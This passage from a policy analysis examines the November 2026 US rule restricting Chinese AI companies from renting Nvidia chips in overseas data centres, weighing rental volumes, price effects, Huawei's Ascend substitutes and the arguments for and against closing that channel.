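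There is better evidence that Moonshot was short of chips. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as its K2 model of a year earlier. Three days later, Huxiu reports, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was nearing the capacity of its clusters. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a trip to Moonshot and other developers, had already found that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese AI back.

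Moonshot's next model, K4, is a clearer case of planned dependence. According to a report from The Information that Huxiu relays, Moonshot signed a lease worth about $150 million for Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, and wanted them for K4. At Datasection's rate of about $3.10 per chip-hour, it would get

$150 million ÷ $3.10 ≈ 48 million chip-hours.

If each B300 did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about two and a half times the realistic rate for an H100, the lease would provide

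48 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is about fifty times what DeepSeek-V3 needed and a third of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. At November 2026 rental prices of more than $7 an hour, the figure would be less than half as large. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has since given up the lease, which was due to start in 2027 at the earliest.

The evidence is also stronger for two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance. Huxiu cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that both were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) says that both seem to have relied mainly on chips leased this way for their most advanced models. DeepSeek reportedly kept its training in China.

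### The rush for chips in November 2026

Chinese companies tried to reserve more chips abroad in the weeks before the rule. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that some had contacted data centres and that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed doing so. The companies feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. The story relies on three unnamed people and gives no quantities, so it is better evidence of the companies' concern than of how many chips they secured.

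At least one very large deal had already failed. On 4 November, according to Huxiu, objections from US officials led Oracle to drop a five-year lease that would have given Tencent about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia for roughly $7 billion. If these were Blackwell chips, they would equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals.

Rental prices fell once Chinese customers could no longer sign large new leases so easily. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, gives figures from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing. The cost of renting a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare chips and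 were offering them to American buyers.

A 7 per cent fall in a month is small after a 70 per cent rise in a year. The fall fits Jain's account, but the figure comes from one company's index, and that company has an interest in trading the spare chips. The fall also began before the rule took effect, perhaps because Nvidia had already told cloud operators to limit their Chinese business. New B300 orders still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which suggests that other customers want most of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent.

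By contrast, black-market prices in China have risen. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the price of a B300 "rack" had surged to $2.8 million. About two weeks later, Stan put the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen at up to $3.4 million. Both prices are probably for a machine with eight chips, because a full rack of 72 at $2.8 million would cost only about $39,000 per chip, less than Datasection agreed to pay legally.

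On that reading, the black-market price is $350,000 per chip, nearly seven times the $52,000 or so that Datasection agreed to pay. The same money would rent a B300 for

$350,000 ÷ $7.19 ≈ 48,700 hours,

or more than five and a half years. So few Chinese companies would have had a financial reason to smuggle chips if they could rent them. A buyer might still prefer a smuggled chip for secret work, or for data that it could not send abroad. These prices also show the risk in closing the channel, since a smuggler who gets one server to Shenzhen can earn more than $2 million. AsiaOne reports that traders had begun stockpiling restricted chips.

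### Could Chinese chips replace rented ones?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important Chinese substitutes. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as an H100. Replacing the 1,026,000 rented H100-equivalents reported by ChinaTalk would therefore take about 1.7 million 910Cs. ChinaTalk estimates that China had acquired only about 650,000 by spring 2026.

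ChinaTalk counts each 910C as 0.77 of an H100, based on its advertised speed. If DeepSeek's figure of 60 per cent is a better guide to actual performance, Chinese-made chips supply less than the table shows, and the rented share is slightly larger.

Huawei struggles to increase production because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also received smuggled memory equal to ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

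Huawei's largest data centres are also far smaller than the largest American one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers. It has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and Epoch expects it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

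That comparison covers two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the countries. It also reflects a lack of good chips more than a lack of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Both totals include data centres for ordinary computing. Once China has enough chips, it may be able to install them quickly. Huxiu reports that Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, plans 800 megawatts of data centres and that the first 120 megawatts took a year to deliver.

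DeepSeek's experience shows what Chinese chips can do and how hard it is to switch to them. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help it train a new model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reported that unstable training, software problems and slow connections between chips repeatedly delayed R2.

By 2026 DeepSeek had progressed enough to use about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the post-training of V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Post-training follows the main training run, improves a model's answers and teaches it to follow instructions. It generally needs far fewer chips than the main run. At DeepSeek's own figure of 60 per cent of an H100 per chip, the 1,000 chips equal about 600 H100s, fewer than the November rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it still said that a shortage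 of high-end computing limited how many users V4-Pro could serve.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a company with enough Chinese chips can train a large model without renting chips abroad, and the main obstacle is the supply of Chinese chips.

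Chinese companies could also buy weaker American chips legally. King reports that US licences cap H200 purchases at 75,000 chips per customer. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so fourteen customers who each bought the maximum could replace all the computing that ChinaTalk estimates is rented. But the Chinese government has discouraged such purchases. Asia Times reports that after Washington announced it would allow H200 sales, Beijing asked major technology companies to consider domestic chips first.

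### The arguments for closing the channel

Supporters of the November rule say it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Mike Lawler, who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act in the House, calls rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls, according to Tan. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

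A government could also remove the inconsistency by selling more chips to China, so the better case for closing the channel depends on what Chinese companies do with the computing power.

Anthropic and many American supporters of strict controls think the country with the most computing power could soon gain a decisive lead. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, they think this because AI models are taking over more of the work of building the next models. They also argue that American developers can risk slowing down for safety only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang and others reply that using AI to help build AI is a normal step in the technology's development.

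Rhodium, a research firm, estimates that strict enforcement would increase the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times what Chinese companies can use to twelve times. But that scenario combines an end to unregulated rentals with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 sales. IFP's forecast for the end of 2027 gives a rough idea of what rentals alone contribute. Without its 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, China's total would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million, and the American advantage would grow by a factor of

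8.8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.5.

A sixfold advantage would become roughly ninefold. The November rule would increase the advantage by less, because it doesn't cover data centres in the United States and BIS may approve some licences.

It is uncertain how long a lead a ninefold advantage would give. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. One reason IFP gives is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The Chinese government has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. A chip shortage could still hurt Chinese developers by limiting their experiments and, as Moonshot found, the number of customers they can serve.

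Supporters also worry about military use. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips for automated targeting, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries, though this isn't evidence that they used it for weapons. Rented chips are useful for training models and analysing intelligence, but Tan says autonomous weapons and some battlefield systems need chips on site. AsiaOne reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the US blacklist. Ending rentals would not have stopped that purchase.

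Rentals may also help Chinese developers compete with the American companies that pay for the same chips. Chinese models received 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone received 61 per cent, according to a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited by Huxiu. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. The November rule would do little to stop this, since an American cloud company can download Kimi K3's published weights and charge American customers to use the model. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has been negotiating a share of the revenue from such services.

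### The arguments for leaving it open

An operator can cut off a tenant who rents chips, but not a customer who has bought them. Tan sees this as a reason to wait, because Washington could suddenly reduce China's computing power if Chinese AI became more threatening, though it could do so only once. But the threat weakens each time a tenant finishes training a model and takes the weights home. Waiting also lets more customers sign long leases. Tan reports that Chinese companies have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years, so a later cut-off would leave more data centres and lenders with losses.

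Rentals could also let American intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI developers. Tan explains that US law allows the agencies to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. This is a good argument for letting Chinese companies rent from Oracle or Microsoft, but a weaker one for letting them rent from an independent operator in Johor. It is also unclear how closely anyone was watching. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would answer. ChinaTalk wants the government to make cloud companies identify their customers, which would provide much of the information without ending the rentals.

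Rhodium considers a compromise in which Chinese companies could rent only from the largest American cloud companies. The US government could monitor the customers more easily, and American companies would keep the revenue, but the American lead would be smaller. The US advantage in computing power would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to five or three times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. Rhodium thinks even this compromise would require enforcement against smuggling and unregulated rentals, since Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to accept the supervision.

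The revenue at stake is considerable. If Chinese companies rented 1,026,000 H100-equivalents as Blackwell chips, at the price in Datasection's contract, they would pay about

(1,026,000 ÷ 2.5) × 8,760 × $3.10 ≈ $11 billion

a year. American suppliers would not necessarily lose that money. Operators that buy Nvidia's chips keep part of the rent, and while orders take months to fill, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. The loss falls first on operators in Asia that have already bought chips for Chinese tenants. Nvidia would lose more if demand elsewhere weakened.

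Huang's main objection is that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, when Washington could instead keep Chinese developers dependent on them. CFR argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up. The production figures support CFR for the next two years, and Beijing was promoting domestic chips even when it could have had more American ones. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only fivefold if it grows quickly. If losing access abroad brought Huawei enough extra customers and engineering help to cause the faster growth, the controls would undermine their own purpose.

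Operators outside China might switch to Huawei too. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, though for now Chinese companies have few to export. An operator that switched would also lose customers who want Nvidia's chips.

Host countries may resent American control over computers in their territory. Tan expects cloud controls to worsen the friction that earlier chip controls caused with allies, and to cost the hosts revenue. Singapore and Malaysia have so far cooperated while asking for better terms, without openly resisting. Any resentment could still matter later, when Washington needs their inspectors to find smuggled chips.

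Some critics doubt that rentals are large enough to matter. Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's 2,300 or so Blackwell chips could adapt a leading model but were far too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest models. But if each Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H800s, INF Tech's 2,304 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in

2,788,000 ÷ (2,304 × 2.5) ≈ 484 hours,

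or about 20 days. ByteDance's and Tencent's planned clusters were also many times larger than INF Tech's.

### Beijing's response

Stan reported on 26 November that China had threatened countermeasures over the November rule. It is unclear what they would be, and Beijing does not appear to have imposed any by early December.

China has retaliated against export controls before. When the United States extended its controls in 2025 to subsidiaries majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese companies, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. American tariffs were part of the reason. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and the American defence industry depends on them, so another restriction could do serious damage.

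Beijing also has a reason not to retaliate, because the rule pushes Chinese companies towards the domestic chips that Beijing already wants them to use. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from fully committing to either strict controls or a deal. BIS reviews licences for large rentals case by case, so it could approve more of them as part of a trade agreement without changing the rule.
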